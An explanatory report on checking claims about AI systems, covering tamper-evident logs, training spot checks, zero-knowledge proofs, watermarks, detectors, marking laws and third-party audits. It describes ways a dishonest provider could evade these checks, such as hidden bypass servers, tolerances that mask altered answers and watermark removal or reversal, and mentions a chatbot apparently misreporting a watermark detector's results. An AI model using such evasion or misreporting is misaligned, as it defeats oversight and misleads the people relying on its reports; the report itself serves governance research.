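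These spot checks use the same calculation as the 500 missing pictures, but the assumptions are sounder here. The provider must hand over hashes for every block before it learns which ones the client will check, so it cannot leave out the incriminating ones. If it skips a quarter of the promised training, checking 5 per cent of the blocks detects this 87 per cent of the time. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the provider tampers with a fifth of the model's parameters in a single step, checking 30 per cent of the blocks may detect it only about half the time.

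For two language models, the recording slowed fine-tuning by 11 to 36 per cent and answering by 4 to 15 per cent. It took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples and about 1 to 4 megabytes for each answer. A service with 10 million requests a day would therefore have to store 8 to 38 terabytes daily.

The true overhead may be higher. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the enclave has to tolerate small mismatches. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a number format AI developers commonly use, the tolerance is wide enough to hide a deliberate change to an answer. They recommend a more precise format for checking answers, but their experiments used bfloat16 by default.

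This method could help support claims about how a company trained its model, which a hash of the finished model cannot do. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that training the same model twice does not produce exactly the same weights, so an inspector cannot repeat the training and compare hashes. Recalculating small blocks within a tolerance avoids this problem for fine-tuning. But it would not show whether Photomill had removed nude pictures from the data used to train its original model, because the checks start from that model.

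### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. Photomill could prove that its model turned a certain prompt into a certain picture without showing anyone the weights.

Photomill first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers. There may be billions of equations, and an inspector who checked them one at a time would repeat the whole computation.

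The inspector can avoid this because two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. The method turns Photomill's many equations into a claim that two polynomials are identical, then compares the polynomials at one random point. If the degree is 3 and there are 2^64 points to choose from, a false claim passes the test with a probability of at most 3/2^64, which is less than one in a million million million. A method called sumcheck uses this test repeatedly to reduce a claim about the sum of 2^30 terms, roughly a billion, to 30 short rounds of questions.

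The inspector can check a proof in seconds at most, but producing one has been very slow for the provider. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that one system needed more than 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a single prompt of 2,048 tokens. Proving one step of light fine-tuning took two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

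Those figures are already out of date for some purposes. In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable published a system that proves 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on one GPU, so a 500-token answer takes less than ten seconds. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the system handles at most 16,000 tokens at a time, which is too few for a conversation of 400 messages with 100 tokens each. A chatbot's safeguards against suicide are most likely to weaken in conversations of that kind. None of the systems in the survey proves the output of an image generator, and most image generators run their network many times for each picture.

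As proofs take less computation to produce, their scope becomes the more important limit. A proof covers only the computation its equations describe. If Photomill's equations include the image model but leave out the filter, a valid proof does not show whether the filter was on.

Each method leaves a regulator with something to take on trust:

| Method | What it can show | What the regulator must still trust |
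|---|---|---|
| Anchored log | Nobody changed the entries after the outside timestamp | The company to record every request, and to record it truthfully |
| Refusal record | Every logged request has one logged result | The company, as above, and the transparency service |
| Attested audit | A particular model got a particular score | The maker of the chip, and the choice of test |
| Spot checks | The provider probably ran the agreed computation | The maker of the chip, and the model it started from |
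| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this output from this input | The underlying mathematics, and whoever decided what the proof should cover |

### Assumptions that a dishonest company can exploit

To apply cryptography or statistics to a question of governance, researchers first have to turn it into something a computer can calculate. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that the whole field relies on faulty assumptions when it does this, and that the systematic mistakes in existing methods create loopholes dishonest companies can use to win trust they don't deserve. The criticism comes from inside the field, since Paris is writing a doctorate on verifying AI with cryptography.

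Relying on Photomill's log requires several assumptions of this kind. One is that the logged system is the only one, which the server in the next room would disprove. Another is that counting requests is enough, although the harm depends on the pictures produced. If a man rewords his request ten times and gets a picture of the woman on the eleventh attempt, the log accurately shows ten refusals and one output, and Photomill could advertise a refusal rate of 91 per cent.

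*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack on a different assumption. Many schemes use zero-knowledge proofs to certify how well a secret model performs on a fixed set of test data. The researchers manipulated the training data to produce a model that earned a certificate for more than 99 per cent accuracy but scored below 30 per cent on new examples of the same kind. The proof was valid, but it was wrong to assume that a model that scored well on the test data would also score well on other examples.

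The same paper contains a good reply to the criticism. Luck and colleagues wrote a stricter definition of what a certificate has to guarantee, designed a general procedure, and proved that it meets the definition. Researchers can sometimes remove a bad assumption once someone has identified it. This works for assumptions about data, which mathematicians can define, but not for the assumption that the user of an illegal picture will report it.

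A defender of logs could add that the alternative is often to take the company's word. To get around an anchored log, a company has to plan the deception in advance and find engineers who will build the bypass and keep quiet about it. That is riskier than deleting files after a complaint, and it would be hard to pass off as an oversight. This argument is convincing when the company is careless or opportunistic, as Photomill seems to be. It is much weaker for a service whose business is illegal pictures, because such a service would build the bypass from the start.

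The danger that Paris, Moon and Guo describe is greatest if an official closes a case because the log is consistent. They want to combine technical checks with other kinds, so here an official could also interview the engineers and ask for a list of every server that holds a copy of the model.

### What it costs to keep the conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and suicidal thoughts, and an image site's log shows who asked for sexual pictures of whom. Complete logs would help investigators, but anyone who broke into them could use them for blackmail.

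Kamimura tries to avoid this by storing only hashes of prompts and photographs. Hashes protect long and unusual texts well, but many requests are short and predictable. Within seconds, a thief could hash a million likely prompts, such as "take her clothes off", and see which appear in the log. Kamimura recommends restricting access, limiting the number of searches and deleting old records. Mixing a secret random number into each prompt before hashing would also stop the thief, but then only Photomill could show which prompt belongs to which entry.

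The rest of an entry also reveals information about users, since times show when a person is active and session numbers link one request to another. Kamimura proposes replacing users' names with pseudonyms and storing the key to the pseudonyms elsewhere. Destroying the key later makes the personal data unreadable but leaves the chain intact.

The bigger problem is that hashes also hide the prompts from the regulator. To measure how often a filter fails on requests to undress real people, someone has to know which requests those were, and a log of hashes shows only how the company labeled them. Photomill could keep the prompts separately and hand them over under a court order, with the hashes proving that it had not altered them, but it would then be storing the conversations after all.

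Photomill could keep only the requests that its filter flagged, but the log would then omit the harmful requests that the filter missed. A random sample would be better. If Photomill kept 1 per cent of requests in full, chosen by a method it could not predict or influence, an inspector could estimate the filter's failure rate while the other 99 per cent stayed private. The sample would be little use to the woman in the picture, since there is a 99 per cent chance that it would not include the request that harmed her. To prove a single event like that, Photomill would need to keep nearly every request.

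Deciding how long to keep logs raises the same conflict. Kamimura suggests at least six months for companies that keep logs voluntarily, two years for regulated companies and five years for the most demanding uses. Photomill kept its logs for thirty days, which was too short for a case that opened two months after the picture was generated. But a log of users' sexual requests going back five years would be a serious liability if someone stole it.

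### Who has to keep logs in the European Union

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties cover AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems in sensitive areas listed in Annex III. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives employment screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure as examples of these areas.

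The duty does not apply yet, because the regulation that introduced the nudification ban also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026.

The logging duty does not cover ordinary image generators or general chatbots, because neither is on the list. It would cover one that its provider designed for a listed purpose, such as assessing job applicants. Software that sorts CVs will therefore need a log from December 2027, but Photomill will not.

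VeritasChain complains that the act does not require protection against tampering even for high-risk systems, so an ordinary text file would comply. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and for other systems it sets out the purposes the log should serve. European bodies are still writing technical standards, which could add requirements such as signatures or outside timestamps. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the new dates will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

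The nudification ban, which applies to image generators, contains no general duty to keep logs, but a provider without records may find it hard to show that its safeguards were adequate. Photomill therefore has a reason to keep a log for its own defence, but it can decide what to record, how long to keep the log and whether to make changes to it detectable by outsiders.

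## What marks on AI-generated content can show

A log helps investigators only if they know whose log to ask for. In one version of the Photomill case, a phone app passed the man's request to whichever image model was cheapest, and the authority never learned which company's system had made the picture. A mark in the picture itself might have identified the company.

Provenance is information about where content came from and how it was made or changed. A generator can supply it by attaching a signed statement to the file or hiding a signal, called a watermark, in the content. If the generator does neither, an outsider can still run a detector that looks for the traces generation tends to leave.

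### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture, such as the date or the camera model. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes a standard for metadata that nobody can alter unnoticed:

1. The generator writes a manifest, a short record of which tool made the picture, and adds a hash of the picture.
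2. It signs the manifest with a private key.
3. If someone edits the picture in a program that follows the standard, the program adds a signed entry describing the change.
4. The viewer's software checks the signatures and recalculates the hash. A mismatch means that somebody has altered the picture or the manifest.

Researchers at Microsoft, which helped to found the coalition, point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a valid manifest does not prove that the content is true (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). It shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, so a staged photograph can have a valid manifest. The researchers also think that an ordinary offline camera cannot give high confidence, because its owner can tamper with it.

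The bigger practical problem is that manifests get lost. A screenshot is a new file without one, and many social media platforms delete metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Most pictures online therefore have no manifest, whether a camera or an AI system made them.

### Watermarks in pictures

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. The most widely used one is Google DeepMind's SynthID. After the generator finishes a picture, a neural network adds a pattern to the pixels that is too faint for people to notice, and a second network can later detect it.

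In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of SynthID for partner companies on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 everyday changes, including compression and shifts in colour, and set each detector to flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures by mistake. At the harshest settings, SynthID's detector found 99.72 per cent of the marked pictures, and the best rival found 83.37 per cent. When they combined several changes, the figures were 98.06 and 55.96 per cent.

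Google was testing its own product, and everyday changes damage a watermark less than deliberate attacks do. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) says that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker with white-box access. Other companies' marks may be more fragile. Meta told Reuters that heavy cropping could remove its marks from an image, according to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication.

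SynthID's partner version can also carry a 136-bit message, more than enough to identify the model that made the picture, which is what the authority needed in the case of the phone app. But detecting a mark is easier than reading its message. At the harshest settings, the detector got about 98 per cent of the bits right, which leaves two or three wrong in each message. After several combined changes, about 14 were wrong. Error-correcting codes can fix some of these errors, but they leave room for a shorter message. An authority might therefore learn that a picture carries a SynthID mark without learning whose model produced it.

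A dishonest person can also try to put a mark where it does not belong. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for making a real picture look synthetic or a synthetic one look real. A politician caught on camera could use the first kind to pass the picture off as synthetic. Gowal and colleagues suggest a defence in which the company stores a fingerprint of each picture it generates and accepts a mark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. The company then has to pay for the storage, and false matches become more common as the collection grows.

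Anyone can check a C2PA signature, but reading a watermark requires the company's detector. If Photomill ran the only detector for its mark, the authority would again have to take Photomill's word when the company said a picture was not one of its own. Public detectors reduce this problem. Google opened its detector to everyone on 6 October 2026, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). The detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, but users may not check pictures in bulk. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards before companies open their detectors, because attackers can learn from the results.

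Two weeks after the opening, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Earlier in the year, journalists who asked Google's chatbot Gemini to look for the mark had got contradictory answers. The Intercept (2026) was first told that a doctored photograph posted by the White House contained the mark, and later that it did not. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, had the same problem with a video. The chatbot may have misreported the detector's results in these cases, but a reader with no other way of seeing those results could not tell.

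Signed metadata and watermarks can compensate for each other's failures. The watermark can contain a number that points to a stored copy of the manifest, so software can recover the manifest if a platform deletes it. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI uses both methods. But the Microsoft researchers examined 60 combinations of signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and only 20 gave a high-confidence answer, according to The Decoder.

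### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is hidden in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, and there are usually several good candidates. In a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token determine a favoured set of tokens, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose from that set. The set changes with every token, so readers see no pattern. Someone with the key can reconstruct each set and count how often the text uses a favoured token.

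In text without the watermark, the share of favoured tokens should be close to γ, the share expected by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *g* is the number in the favoured set. The numerator is the surplus over chance, and the denominator is the typical size of a random fluctuation. With 200 tokens, γ = 0.5 and 130 favoured tokens, the surplus is 30 and the typical fluctuation is about 7.1, so *z* is about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

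Short texts give much weaker evidence. A sentence falsely claiming that a local official went to prison for fraud might be 15 tokens long. If ten of them are in the favoured set, *z* is only 1.3, and chance alone would produce at least ten about 15 per cent of the time.

Rewriting weakens the signal too. If an editor changes enough words to halve the surplus in the 200-token text, *z* falls to 2.1. According to i-SCOOP's summary of Google's documentation, heavy rewriting and translation reduce confidence, and the method works less well on factual answers because the model has fewer ways to vary the wording without getting the facts wrong.

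### Detectors and the base rate

Detectors that look for traces of generation work without help from the company whose system made the picture. Engineers usually train them on real and generated examples. Gowal and colleagues consider them generally less reliable than watermarks. Even when a detector correctly identifies a picture as generated, it usually doesn't show which system made it.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave 15 authentic images to five commercial detectors in 2026. Two detectors made no mistakes, while the other three wrongly called one, three and six of the images AI-generated. Fifteen images are too few to rank the detectors, since one that gets all 15 right could still be wrong about up to 18 per cent of real images.

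Even a detector that makes few mistakes can be wrong about most of the images it flags when AI images are rare. Suppose a platform checks a million images, and 10,000 of them (1 per cent) are AI-made. The detector finds 95 per cent of these, which is 9,500. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 990,000 real images, which is 9,900. Only 49 per cent of the flagged images are AI-made, so if the platform labelled them all as AI-made, just over half of the labels would be wrong.

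The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker who examines only suspicious pictures. If half of 10,000 such pictures are AI-made, it correctly flags 4,750 and wrongly flags 50, so 99 per cent of its flags are right. A company's advertised accuracy figure is therefore little help in judging how far to trust a flag until one knows what the detector will check.

### How many marks reach the viewer

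Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, made pictures with 50 popular image generators and looked for marks that software could read. They found them in the output of 19 systems, or 38 per cent. The results depended heavily on who ran the service:

| Type of service | Systems tested | Systems with a mark in at least some pictures |
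|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 |
| Service that names the outside model it uses | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 |
| Service that hides whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

Twelve systems relied on metadata, which is easy to lose. The researchers could not test for watermarks whose detectors were secret, so they may have missed some. The low counts among small services still matter, because a company like Photomill is far more likely to resemble one of them than to resemble Google. Marks that a developer adds in its own product do not automatically carry over to services that rent its model.

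Adoption has grown since then. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID, according to Rijo. If 38 per cent of the 10,000 AI images in the earlier example carried a watermark, and the platform used a detector as accurate as SynthID's was in Google's test, nearly four in five of its flags would now be right. But the detector would still not flag about 6,200 AI images. A randomly chosen image would have a 1 per cent chance of being AI-made before the test, and still a 0.6 per cent chance if the detector didn't flag it.

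A mark also has to stay with the content when someone posts it on a platform. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to several platforms. None kept its C2PA data or let users see it, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to read, according to the AI Incident Database.

In a larger test in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

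Part of the problem is that companies use different marks. Meta's generator writes "AI-generated" into a standard metadata field that Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently do not, according to IPTC, the news industry body that maintains the field. Meta, which sits on the C2PA steering committee, could fix this by adding C2PA data.

The platforms' promises were public and anyone with an account could test them, so an inability to check from outside does not explain why labelling rates stayed low for two years. Companies that responded to the first audit did not dispute its findings. Every platform except Instagram did better in the second audit. The publicity may have helped, but new laws were also approaching.

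### Duties to mark

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, the day the nudification ban took effect. As Jarovsky explains, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, as it is under the ban, so Photomill, with its turnover of €500,000, could be fined at most €15,000.

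The duty covers free and open-source systems, but not tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, but it does not cover personal use, so the man who sent his former colleague's picture to a group chat would have had no duty under the Act to label it.

A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in June 2026 fills in some of the detail. Providers that sign it agree to combine signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). They also agree to offer a detector. Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance, so it may influence even providers that have not signed.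 Stanciuc's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed the code and began marking the output of its chatbot, Claude, worldwide.

California and China have comparable rules. China has had labelling duties since 2023 and added more detailed ones in September 2025.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of generative AI systems | Providers with more than a million monthly users | Providers of AI content services |
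| What they must add | A machine-readable mark | A hidden mark naming the provider, system version and date, plus the option of a visible one | Visible labels on content that could mislead, and hidden metadata |
| What platforms must do | Nothing under Article 50 | From January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data, keep it where feasible and show it | Check for metadata and label posts as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content |

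California's law comes closest to covering the whole route from generator to viewer. From January 2027, it will also forbid sites that host AI systems from knowingly offering one that does not mark its output, which could affect some of the small services whose output Rijsbosch and colleagues found unmarked. From 2028, cameras and phones made for sale in the state must offer provenance data. But the law requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, and Young and colleagues say that no current method achieves this.

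China's label for suspected content relies on detectors that look for traces, so the base-rate problem applies to it. The Chinese rules also let a provider supply content without a visible label if a user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the content. The provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

Early compliance has been poor. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI's Grok. Seven appeared to have no public detector, in apparent breach of the new rules. Only one of the existing detectors recognised all the test images from its own company's generator. As with the platforms, the two organisations found this out within weeks and without special access.

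### What origin settles for each kind of harm

Marks help most when the harm is deception. In July 2026 a picture of U.S. Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely on social media. Fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). A fake like this loses much of its power over people who see the correction.

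A watermark alone does not show how much of a picture is fake. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports that, according to Google, its mark cannot distinguish an invented image from a real one modified with AI. A senator's press officer who brightens a genuine photograph with an AI tool could leave the same mark as someone who generates a fake one. A C2PA manifest can record where the edits are, if it is still attached to the file.

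Marks can help an authority trace a sexual deepfake to the generator that made it. That would have helped in the phone app case, but not with the pictures Grok posted on X in January, which appeared under Grok's name. The European ban depends on whether the person in the picture consented, which a watermark cannot show. Photomill could add a signed statement that the woman had agreed, but the signature would only prove that Photomill made the statement.

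A label does not undo the injury either. The woman's colleagues can learn from it that she never posed for the picture, which helps her somewhat, but they have still seen it. In the United States, a prominent label might help the man who posted the picture. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic pictures, and he could argue that nobody would mistake a picture stamped "AI-generated" for a real one. A court might well reject that argument, since the picture would be just as realistic without the stamp.

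Police who find images of child sexual abuse need to know whether there is a real child to rescue. A mark could help them decide which cases to pursue first, but they could not safely treat a marked image as purely synthetic, because someone may have made it from a photograph of a real child.

When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the source is rarely in dispute, because people usually know that they are talking to a chatbot. A watermark is more useful to an official whom a chatbot has falsely accused of fraud. If the provider calls the official's screenshot a forgery, a watermark in the text could help show that the chatbot wrote the accusation. But a single sentence is usually too short to test for a watermark, and the official would need the provider's key or detector to run the test.

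Unmarked pictures will probably be most common where the abuse is worst. A nudification site that ignores the ban has little reason to comply with a marking duty that has a lower maximum fine, and people who run a downloaded model at home can choose software that adds no mark.

An honest provider's marks may even give a dishonest one an excuse. If the authority shows Photomill an unmarked picture, the company can reply that it marks everything it makes, so the picture must have come from somewhere else. Inspectors can check whether Photomill marks its pictures now, but they would need copies that other users saved in March to find out whether it did so then.

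## Whether mandatory audits change what companies do

If a new law makes Photomill hire an outside auditor every year, the company will probably prefer one who charges little and asks few questions, and it may not rehire an auditor who reports that the filter misses 3 requests in 100. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could also choose their own auditors, and economists ran a randomised trial there to test what would happen if they couldn't.

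### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably inventing readings. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use, and its review of them was mostly a formality.

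The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed system for two years:

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20 per cent of readings without warning |
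| What the auditor earns by being accurate | Nothing extra | In the second year, 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the worst quarter |

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated some readings in the usual system, so the researchers could compare the two systems. In the usual system, 29 per cent of audits falsely put pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

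About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the reformed group. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for factories far above the limit. More honest reports reduced pollution mainly at factories whose owners had reason to fear those penalties.

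The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. Auditors' readings jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered. The reforms also did nothing about factories that ignored the audit requirement. About 30 per cent of factories in each group filed no audit in a typical year.

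Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries. The conflict of interest they studied applies readily to AI because it depends on who hires the auditor, but the measurements are harder to apply. Two laboratories can test the same waste water by the same method and compare the result with a limit in milligrams per litre, whereas nobody has set a limit for how often a nudification filter may fail.

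Audits of AI systems may be easier to repeat than audits in other fields. A second team could rerun a thousand prompts in an afternoon, as long as the company had kept the audited model. If a second team repeated a random 20 per cent of audits, an auditor who falsified ten audits would have an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them repeated (1 − 0.8^10).

Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. Very few organisations can examine a leading AI model in depth, and most of them need the goodwill of the same few companies. An auditor that gave one of these companies a bad report would probably have to deal with it again soon.

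### New York City's hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

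For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants.

The study could not show that any of the employers were breaking the law, though about 95 per cent of them might appear to be. The law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example by producing a score that counts for more than any other factor. Two employers can use identical software, and only the one that gives the score more weight will need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how it uses the software to make decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer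 published an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why the law did not require it.

The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published the results. This may make business sense, because publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

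*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a later search that took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection of audits. The search found 116 audits, covering only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law does not cover all such software.

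They also found that missing data could hide a failure. In the example above, suppose another 20 women applied without stating their sex, and none of them got through. An audit that left them out would give a ratio of 0.8. Including them would lower the women's success rate to 40 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that many of the audited tools could be below the 0.8 threshold once such missing data is accounted for.

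In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

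Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a duty to disclose information works only if an agency has the expertise to pick out what matters and verify it. When they wrote, they thought no U.S. agency was well placed to audit AI systems. Governments can rely on private auditors instead, but Guha and colleagues consider it notoriously difficult to ensure that those auditors are independent and accurate.

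New York left the auditing to private firms and then failed to check their work. The 17 possible violations were in documents the department already had. For those companies, the enforcement view explains the failure better than the verification-first view. For the hundreds of employers that published nothing, the department could not know whether the law applied unless it found out how they used their software. The law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, according to *Null Compliance*.

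### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies audits to content harms directly. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union must assess their own risks and pay for a yearly independent audit, as Google (2025) notes in its response to its own audit. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty.

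In the first round of audits, in 2024, Wikipedia was the only one of 19 services without a negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In the second, 19 of 21 services received a negative overall opinion. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) counts opinions on individual duties and finds that negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent between the two rounds. Both counts can be right, because failing one duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative.

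KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, describes the change as a steady improvement. That may be true, but the share of negative opinions can also fall because auditors become more lenient or decline to give an opinion.

A company's negative audit opinions can disappear without the company making the changes its auditor recommended, as happened with X. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all the first-round audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and found that only X received negative opinions on its duties to assess and reduce risks. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, said X had not properly examined how its recommendation system, advertising and moderation affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations because the European Commission was already investigating the same duties. It then replaced FTI with BDO,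 which followed an industry group's guidance that auditors should often withhold a conclusion on any duty under investigation. As a result, the next report no longer contained negative opinions on those duties.

The industry group's guidance exists because the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor has not seen. But auditors who follow it give no opinion on the duties that worry the regulator most. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress had already received no opinion on some risk duties in the first round of audits for the same reason.

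When auditors did reach a conclusion about risk, they mostly examined paperwork. Albert found that they checked whether a platform had a documented process and had listed a response to each risk. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular launch had needed an assessment. One-click editing of other people's photographs seems to be the kind of feature this duty is meant to cover, but X's risk reports continued to leave out Grok after X's first audit.

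The auditors had little to measure the platforms against. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, notes that financial auditors have standards built up over decades, while platforms report in different formats and use different measures. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that some compliance benchmarks came from the platforms themselves. An auditor who uses a company's own benchmark can establish that the company followed its plan, but not that the plan was good.

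The audits were still of some use. Zornetta found that they exposed significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their transparency duties, which outsiders would have struggled to find in the platforms' own reports. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* shows that content moderation received the most negative opinions in the second round, so a regulator looking for weak spots could start there.

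Changes in conduct are harder to find. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, a joint analysis with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared the platforms' first two published sets of risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate. The clearest change at X followed the Commission's own investigation and fine. In July 2026 the Commission approved a plan covering transparency and researchers' access to data, which X has six months to carry out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

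Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found the third and latest round of reports so long and legalistic that their outlet built an AI tool to search them.

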